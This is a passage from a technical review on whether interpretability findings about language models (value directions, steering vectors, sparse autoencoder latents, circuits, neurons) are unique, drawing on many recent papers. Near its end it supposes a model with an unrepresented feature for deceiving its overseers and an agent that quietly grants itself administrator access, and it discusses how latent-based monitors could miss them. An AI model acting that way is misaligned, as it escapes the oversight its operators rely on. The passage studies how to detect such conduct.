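Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a remedy in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start at the model's output, where each possible next token has a vector, and the model scores the token by multiplying this vector with the final activation. Stretching the activations and shrinking the token vectors to match leaves every score the same, so the scores can't determine which angles are correct. Their "causal inner product" is a way of measuring angles that puts two concepts at right angles if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are an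 example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. Under some further statistical assumptions, one such measure is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. If someone stretches the axes, u, v and C all change, but the result doesn't.

The causal inner product relies on an assumption about which concepts can vary freely, and that assumption is doubtful for values. Schwartz's theory, the source of the ten values that Han and colleagues use, arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together, while benevolence and power tend to conflict. If a model's values are related in this way, the assumption doesn't determine the angles between them. The causal inner product is also computed from token vectors, which may be a poor guide to the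 geometry of the middle layers, where most value vectors come from. A researcher could use the covariance of the activations instead, but that depends on which texts produced them.

### Conditions that make a decomposition unique

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic case in which data alone can identify feature directions. It assumes that each activation is a mixture x = As, where s lists the strengths of hidden features and the columns of A are their directions. If the strengths are statistically independent and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the data determine the directions up to order, sign and scale.

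Whether independence can identify the original axes depends on the shape of the distribution. If two independent features each take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, their scatter plot fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the coordinates are no longer independent, because when the first is near its maximum, the second must be close to zero. Independence therefore identifies the original axes. If the two features instead follow independent bell curves with the same spread, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so independence can't identify the axes.

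The result depends on the mixing being linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that if the mixing can be any smooth function, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components. One construction gives each reply a percentile for length among all replies and a percentile for honesty among replies of the same length. These two percentiles are independent. Ranking honesty first, then length among equally honest replies, gives a different independent pair. Both pairs preserve all the information about length and honesty.

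Locatello and colleagues (2019) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that, without further assumptions, for any model that separates independent factors, there are infinitely many other models that fit the same data but thoroughly mix the factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way, without labels, to identify the ones that separated the factors well.

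Extra information can restore uniqueness. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) showed this for the nonlinear case by adding an observed variable, such as time or a category label, that changes the distribution of each factor. The factors must be independent once that variable is known, and the variable must have enough different settings. A study of a model's values might use the persona as this variable, but it would need many personas that change the strengths of the values in sufficiently different ways.

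Sparse autoencoders rely on another assumption, that only a few features are active at a time. The first section gave two exact decompositions of the activation (4, 0, 2), using the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). If only one of these directions were ever active at a time, the activations would lie on three lines, and a plot would show the directions. If two are often active together, the points fill the space between the lines, which makes the lines harder to find. Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved a general version in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* Suppose that every activation uses at most k directions, and that no two different selections of k directions and strengths give the same activation. Then, with samples from enough different combinations, any dictionary that reproduces the data with at most k directions per activation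 must consist of the same directions, up to order and scale.

The theorem assumes an exact fit, which sparse autoencoders don't achieve, and experiments are needed to test whether training finds the same dictionary twice. Sparsity can also help with steering. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues) proposes applying a sparse autoencoder to the differences between activations when several concepts change at once, instead of writing contrasting pairs for one concept at a time. Only the changes need to be sparse, which is easier to arrange.

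### Do values meet these conditions?

Topic directions probably come closest to meeting the conditions for a unique decomposition. Most texts aren't about honesty, so a feature for that topic would usually be inactive, and texts about honesty discuss it alongside many different subjects.

Expression directions are less promising. Almost every reply is honest to some degree, so the honesty direction is rarely inactive. Honesty also tends to occur with other qualities that developers train for, such as care for the user. Suppose that honesty and care vary equally across a model's replies, with a correlation of 0.8. ICA returns uncorrelated components, so it can't return both. It could return their sum and difference, which are uncorrelated and which a researcher might call "general goodness" and "bluntness". If honesty is also the sum of many small influences, its distribution across replies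 will tend towards a bell curve, the one shape that prevents ICA from separating components.

Evaluative directions fit the sparsity assumption worst. A preference vector gives every task a score, and the zero point of fitted utilities is arbitrary, so no score naturally counts as the feature being off. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries therefore seem to apply best to the sense of "value direction" that is least informative about what a model values.

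Values may still have privileged directions, but these theorems are unlikely to identify them without labels, choices or interventions to supply the missing information.

### The null-space argument for steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main argument keeps the model's weights fixed. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small push on the model's scores for every possible next token, so that adding cv to the activation changes the scores by about c·Jv. If a vector n has no effect, meaning Jn = 0, then

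J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as v does. The vectors with no effect form the null space of J. For example, if the output depends on only the first two of three coordinates, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) steer identically, although they are 74 degrees apart.

The algebra is correct, but this kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the two vectors differ only in a part that doesn't affect the output. A researcher could drop that part.

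The size of the null space is less certain. The proof applies only to small pushes, for which the linear approximation holds, and only if J has a null space. The dimensions of J don't guarantee one, because the models in the study have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers in each activation and far more possible tokens. The final normalisation discards the length of the last vector in the stream, which does guarantee one direction with almost no effect for each prompt. But that direction generally changes from prompt to prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath define two steering vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt.

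Their latest version, from April 2026, estimates 139 effective dimensions for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 for Llama-3.1-8B, which would leave about 93% and 99% of the space as null space. However, they estimated these numbers from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from J, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. The two methods can give different results because a direction along which activations hardly vary may still have a large effect when someone moves the activations along it. The estimate is also limited by the number of prompts. With one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would find a null space of at least 90% in either model, regardless of J.

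The experiments test whether altered vectors still steer the model. In an earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath built difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts each. They then added a random perpendicular vector to each one and compared the texts produced with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. The average difference was about 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama; 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

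Geometry alone could explain this. The sum contains all of v, so in the linear approximation it should have the full effect of v plus any effect of the added vector. If the added vector is at right angles to v and equally long, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with v, and shrinking it to the length of v leaves 71% of v's effect. A shorter added vector makes less difference. The earlier version set the strength of the addition so that the sum would be about as long as v. But adding a vector at right angles to v always makes the sum longer than v, so without rescaling, the addition would have to be small. The latest version adds vectors of length 1 but doesn't give the length of v. If v had a length of 10, the cosine would be 0.995, and the experiment would be comparing two nearly identical vectors.

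The workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reported a retained effect of 95 to 100%, a claim that the latest version no longer makes. In the detailed results, figures in this range come from trials that left out v and steered with the random vector alone. These figures can't be evidence for the null-space argument, because a vector in the null space would have no effect on its own. More likely, the scores barely responded to steering. They were based on lists of marker words and features such as sentence length, and Venkatesh and Kurapath mention that some reached their ceiling. If unsteered replies also scored close to the maximum, any vector would appear to retain nearly 100% of the effect.

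The latest version also contains evidence against a purely null-space explanation. Orthogonal vectors of the same length as the steering vector changed Qwen's token scores about as much as steering did, so they weren't in the null space. According to Venkatesh and Kurapath, a random vector may disturb the model as much as the steering vector does, but it doesn't push the trait in a consistent direction.

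That explanation is plausible, and it points to a more serious ambiguity. A formality score is a single number, and on any one prompt a small push v changes it by g·v, where g is the score's gradient (its rate of change along each coordinate). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, one can alter v in 4,095 independent ways without changing g·v. These vectors would all make the text equally formal, but they could have very different side effects.

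One could choose the shortest vector that achieves a given change, but which vector is shortest depends on how one measures length. With the weights w = (1, 2) from the rotation example, the shortest push that raises the result by 5 is (1, 2). If one stretches the first axis by 2, finds the shortest push there and converts it back to the original coordinates, the push is about (0.29, 2.35). Using more prompts and more measures of the output, including side effects, would narrow the choice.

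### Many circuits and algorithms for one network

A value might involve several steps of computation, such as recognising that a claim is false and then declining to make it. Explanations of this kind are also often not unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. For instance, XOR can be "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A".

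They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for their intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, copied in part of its internal state from a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

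These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four input combinations, even if training adds noise to them, so it constrains an explanation very little. A circuit also only has to be sufficient to pass the test. A network with two redundant routes to the same answer contains at least two sufficient circuits, but if it uses both, the correct explanation includes both. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation only has to support prediction and control. But they also found that preferring the simplest circuit didn't single one out, and they say that others must show that the problem goes away in larger models.

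In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about causal abstraction, a standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher chooses a reversible map that translates activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces their values with those from another input, translates back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The network passes if its outputs match those of the algorithm after the same swap is made to the variable.

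"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task passes the test for causal abstraction in every network that solves the task. The result depends on four further assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Every output is reachable from every layer. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

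The reason is that each input has its own activation, so the activation identifies the input. A complex enough map can use this to compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and put it in the right place. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the required output. The map is then doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments have found such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights, which hadn't learned anything, perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task. Trained models too small to do the task also showed strong matches. But for a different task, the match with one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps weren't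 powerful enough.

Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in a model with 410 million parameters only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed its progress on the task. This is encouraging for value directions, because probes and steering vectors are linear and so can't create a match as freely. It also suggests running the same search on a model with random weights as a control. However, restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the model stores the value linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow if it doesn't.

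### What the theorems leave open for a trained model

The theorems show that accurate reconstruction or successful steering alone is not enough to infer that a decomposition is unique, but they don't determine how different the alternatives are in a particular model. Two valid honesty directions might be 5 degrees apart and agree on almost every text, in which case a safety monitor could use either. But they might also be 80 degrees apart and disagree as soon as the topic changes, and then a monitor that used the wrong one could miss lies.

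A fixed model provides information that the general theorems don't use, because its weights determine which directions later layers respond to. Researchers could measure this by computing J on a wide range of prompts and checking how much of a proposed value vector affects the output on any of them. They could also check how often the projection of the model's activations onto that vector is near zero, and whether it varies separately from the projections for other values. If later layers respond to only a small part of the vector, or if the projections for two supposedly different values always rise and fall together, the data do not support treating the vector as the model's own representation of that value.

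## Experiments that retrain and resize sparse autoencoders

The theorems do not establish how different two valid decompositions of the same model would be. Researchers can investigate this with sparse autoencoders. They keep the language model fixed, change one of their choices about the autoencoder, train a new one and check which latents reappear.

### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. The seed is unrelated to the language model, so if a latent appears with one seed but not another, the model's activations alone didn't determine it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

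Since latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 from one autoencoder has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.7 with B2 from another, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.75. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

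By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the small model. On average, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent fired, but the latent's partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

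A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But it is an angle of 46 degrees, so one of two "shared" latents could still activate on some texts where the other doesn't. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or had more latents active at a time, and more when they were trained longer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

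Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and checked how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match for each latent. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5% of them. Training for longer reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8%.

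The type of autoencoder matters too. The ReLU type uses a penalty like the one in the first section. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each token. JumpReLU switches off any latent below a learned threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them with 16,384 latents each:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variation in activations captured | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
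|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the more stable types of sparse autoencoder reconstruct the activations less accurately, so a researcher who picks the type with the best reconstruction also picks the one whose latents depend most on the seed.

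The unstable latents seem to be less important. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, then did the same with sets of unstable ones. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable latents fire less often, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words. Their small effect is reassuring for common features but less so for values, because a latent for a rarely expressed value would also have little effect on predictions averaged over ordinary text, even if it mattered a great deal in the few conversations where it fired.

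Unstable latents rarely reappear when an autoencoder is retrained, but the region of activation space they cover does. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. In the plane, they found different directions each time, and a given latent had about a one in four chance of reappearing. If a model stored its values in the circle of Schwartz's theory, which also lies in a plane, an autoencoder might find the plane with every seed but divide it into different "values" each time. In GPT-2, the region covered by unstable latents is much bigger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability arises in this way.

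To get more consistent latents, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled those from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Other researchers have tried tying the directions to the training data or imposing an order on the latents. These methods can remove differences caused by the random seed, but not a bias that every run shares, such as one caused by the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty.

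### Changing the size of the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues first reported feature splitting in 2023. In an example that Leask and colleagues recount, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This could mean that larger dictionaries describe the same things in finer detail. If so, a small dictionary would be less detailed but still accurate, and it would miss nothing important.

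Leask and colleagues tested this idea by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They compared each latent in a larger dictionary with every latent in a smaller one. They classed it as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise.

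Adding a novel latent to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding a reconstruction latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because it duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contributed. If each contributes 4 units along the same direction, for example, the total is 8 when it should be 4. Leask and colleagues therefore replaced the corresponding latents in the smaller dictionary with the reconstruction latents. By alternating between adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents, they could expand a dictionary of 768 latents to 1,536, and then in stages to 12,288, with the reconstruction improving on average at each step.

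Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest relatives in the smallest dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Where this latent fired, the smallest dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, about twice the increase in the larger dictionary. The smallest dictionary therefore leaves out some features. The number of latents counted as novel depends partly on the 0.7 cosine threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose after looking at the data. They used 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on a different model.

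Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which splitting can't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate what may be happening with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but then a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. This makes the larger dictionary sparser, but it doesn't make "blue square" more basic than "blue" and "square".

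To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. This *meta-SAE* used about four of its 2,304 entries to reconstruct each of the 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

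The meta-SAE captured about 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. Many latents therefore have recognisable parts, but those parts leave out much of what distinguishes the latents from each other. The parts may not be the basic units either, because the meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder whose size someone chose. Its entries closely resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which suggests that it found another level of detail rather than the most basic one.

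Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is close to Dennett's view that more than one description of the same pattern can be good. For studying values, this means the number of latents is a poor guide to how a model is organised. One dictionary might have a single latent for seeking power, and a larger one might have separate latents for winning elections, controlling subordinates and escaping supervision, so counting latents would not show whether the model has one disposition or three.

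### How a general latent comes to have gaps

When a larger dictionary adds specific latents, a general latent may remain but stop firing in some cases where it should. This is called feature absorption, and it happens because training favors sparsity. Suppose an ordinary honest reply has the activation h, and a reply that admits a mistake has the activation h + m, where h and m are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every admission of a mistake is honest, so m never appears without h.

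A dictionary with separate latents for h and m uses one active latent for an ordinary honest reply and two for an admission, while a merged dictionary with latents for h and h + m uses one for either. Both reconstruct every reply perfectly, so minimising the number of active latents favours the merged dictionary. The penalty in the first section, which adds up strength times length, also favours it, because the penalty for an admission is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, with the merged one.

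For this to work, the honesty latent has to be off when the merged latent is on, or the reconstruction would contain h twice. This happens if the encoder computes the honesty latent's strength as h·x − m·x, which is 1 for an ordinary honest reply and 0 for an admission of a mistake. Someone reading the texts that activate this latent most strongly would see only honest replies and could reasonably label it "honesty". That label would be wrong for every admission of a mistake, because the reply is honest but the latent is off.

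Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a real case using a simpler property, the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on most tokens that start with "s". It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for starting with "s", about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

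They then tested whether the model was using that information. Switching off the "short" latent impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction. The specific latent had therefore taken over the general latent's role for this word.

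Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The method probably misses cases, because it counts only those in which the general latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes over. In artificial data with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Many value concepts are related in this way. For example, every bribe is corrupt and every forged reference is dishonest.

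Matryoshka autoencoders are one proposed remedy that directly addresses the cause of absorption. They have a small dictionary inside a larger one, and the small one has to reconstruct the activations on its own. In the honesty example, the inner dictionary might have no room for a separate latent for admissions, so its honesty latent would have to fire on them. However, the researcher still has to choose the size of each inner dictionary, and so decide which concepts are general enough to go there.

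### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers usually treat a latent as meaningful if a description of it predicts where it fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this evidence on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the models' activations and had a language model describe the latents. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions predicted where the latents fired about as well as they did for the trained version.

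A random network can pass this test because each token still enters it as its own fixed list of numbers, and later layers preserve much of that information. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random list, the scores fell almost to chance. The scores also didn't capture a difference between the latents of random and trained models. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A latent labeled "power" might therefore be little more than a detector for the word, so the first things to check are whether it fires on power struggles described in other words and whether it stays off when "power" means electricity.

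To test whether a latent depends on anything the model learned, retraining the sparse autoencoder with different seeds works better than scoring the latent's description. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model trained and restricted the dictionary. In one version, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, a soft-frozen JumpReLU dictionary captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. In BatchTopK dictionaries, descriptions of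 soft-frozen latents were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for fully trained latents. Soft-frozen latents also worked as well as fully trained ones for editing facts, such as changing which country the model places Paris in without changing the language it associates with the city.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores aren't enough to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features. The strongest of these results support that conclusion less than they seem to, because a soft-frozen direction is only partly random. It can turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of 0.8), and at that angle the learned component is 0.6 times as long as the full vector. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions did clearly worse, capturing 58% of the variation and scoring about 0.6 on editing, compared with about 0.73 for a trained dictionary.

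Even the fixed dictionaries did well on one important test. For concepts such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the examples. At one sparsity level, the best latents from fixed random directions were 70% accurate, the same as those from a trained dictionary. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who looks for the latent that best separates power-seeking texts from others will always find one, so they need to know how well the best latent in a random dictionary would have done.

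### Tests with known features

In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which differs only in limiting active latents per batch of tokens rather than per token, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations.

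In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka only 7–9%, although all four captured about 71% of the variation. Almost all the recovered features were common. The result for Matryoshka doesn't show whether it prevents absorption, because the features were independent and there was nothing to absorb. The test was also hard, with 32 times as many features as dimensions. But if real dictionaries miss rare features in the same way, a model could have a rarely used feature for deceiving its overseers that no latent represents.

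TopK did best on the artificial data, even though in real models its latents depend more on the seed than ReLU latents do. Dictionaries need to be tested both against known features and for stability on the model itself, because a stable dictionary can be wrong in the same way every time, and a method that does well on artificial data can still be unstable on a real model.

Developers of new autoencoders usually support their claims with SAEBench, a collection of tests for comparing dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests by repeating each one on the same autoencoder, tracking scores during training, and comparing some of them with ground truth on synthetic data. Two of the six failed badly. One of these, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on data in which two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor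 and being male. It then measures how much switching off the latents for one property corrects the classifier's bias. At the standard setting, the test ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it switched off 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores.

The other failed test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the latents for one category damages a classifier for that category and leaves classifiers for other categories intact. In one setting, repeated runs on the same autoencoder differed by about a quarter of the average score. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as training went on, although a trained autoencoder should score higher than an untrained one.

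The most reliable test was one that finds small sets of latents that can classify texts, especially in a version with 113 datasets instead of 5. But when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores differed between designs by more than chance variation, and 4 of those 7 only measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best design was different for each seed. Small reported improvements between architectures may therefore be noise. Chanin didn't audit the measure of absorption, so these results don't undermine the evidence that absorption occurs.

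### Steering with latents

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by whether its latents are useful for steering what a model writes. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this by having a language model rate steered replies on fluency, following the instruction and including a target concept. In its original results, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods such as prompting and difference in means.

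Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the autoencoders did badly partly because their latents had poor labels. They relabelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using the tags people put on posts in 11 forums of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas the original study had used one strength for all. With labels from several of the forums, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but still fell short of prompting.

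This shows that some latents are much better for steering than a random sample would suggest. It is weaker evidence that they rival LoRA, because the LoRA score came from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The labels are topics, such as baseball, so the results concern topic directions, not the expression of values.

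Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared how easily latents could be described with how well they worked for steering, in 90 autoencoders for three models. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These steered much better than latents selected by an earlier method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared, so neither a clear label nor a strong effect is a reason to expect the other.

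### One power-seeking latent in one dictionary

Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on a model and finds a latent that fires when characters in a text scheme for power. The easiest useful check is to train several more with different seeds. If the latent had only an even chance of appearing in each new run, it would appear in all five of five runs about 3% of the time, so five matches would be good evidence that it doesn't depend on the seed. They would not show that the model uses the latent's direction as a unit, because all six dictionaries share the same size, sparsity rule and training texts. The researcher should vary those as well.

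If the latent doesn't reappear in the new dictionaries, the model may still represent something about power. The researcher could check whether a combination of other latents in those dictionaries covers the same direction and, if so, report the whole group of directions instead of just one.

Before using the latent as a monitor, the researcher also needs to test it on examples chosen without using any dictionary, including kinds of power-seeking specific enough to have their own latents. For example, an agent that quietly gives itself administrator access might activate a latent for computer permissions and leave the power-seeking latent at zero. The researcher can compare the latent with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, no autoencoder's best latents classified as well as such a probe. So if the probe detects power-seeking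 in a transcript where the latent is inactive, the researcher should check for absorption before concluding that the probe is wrong.

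## Neurons and weights as a basis the model itself supplies

Retraining a sparse autoencoder changes which latents it finds, but a model's neurons stay the same whoever studies them. They sit in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each token separately and alternate with attention blocks that move information between tokens. If neurons turned out to be meaningful, researchers would have a set of units they didn't have to choose.

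### What a neuron computes

In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron has three lists of weights. Multiplying the block's input by two of these lists gives a gate g and a signal u. The neuron's activation is the single number

a = S(g) × u

where S is a smooth function that stays near zero when g is negative and approaches g when g is large. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. With g = −3 and u = 2, it is only about −0.3. The remaining list is a vector w, as long as the residual stream, and the neuron adds a·w to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore interpret a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. If u is negative, the neuron pushes the stream the opposite way. Researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units, because they respond to different inputs.

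One could reorder the neurons, double the weights that produce u and halve w, or reverse the sign of both, without changing what the model does. But mixing two neurons would change the model's behaviour, because S acts on each gate separately. The model therefore fixes its neurons up to order, sign and scale, and the uniqueness theorems for independent components guarantee no more than this. This makes neurons privileged, but they could still be incomprehensible.

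### Why researchers left neurons

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage described in the first section. Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to represent three topics. It could represent cooking as (1, 0), chess as (0, 1) and sailing as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then fires for both cooking and sailing. A text about cooking and chess gives (1, 1), which looks like a text strongly about sailing, but if such texts are rare, the model seldom confuses the two. The model could equally have used (0.7, 0.7) for chess, so the topics that share a neuron need not be related. To study such a model, researchers would first have to separate the topics, and they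 use sparse autoencoders to do this.

By 2023, the evidence against neurons looked strong. In the work that reported feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

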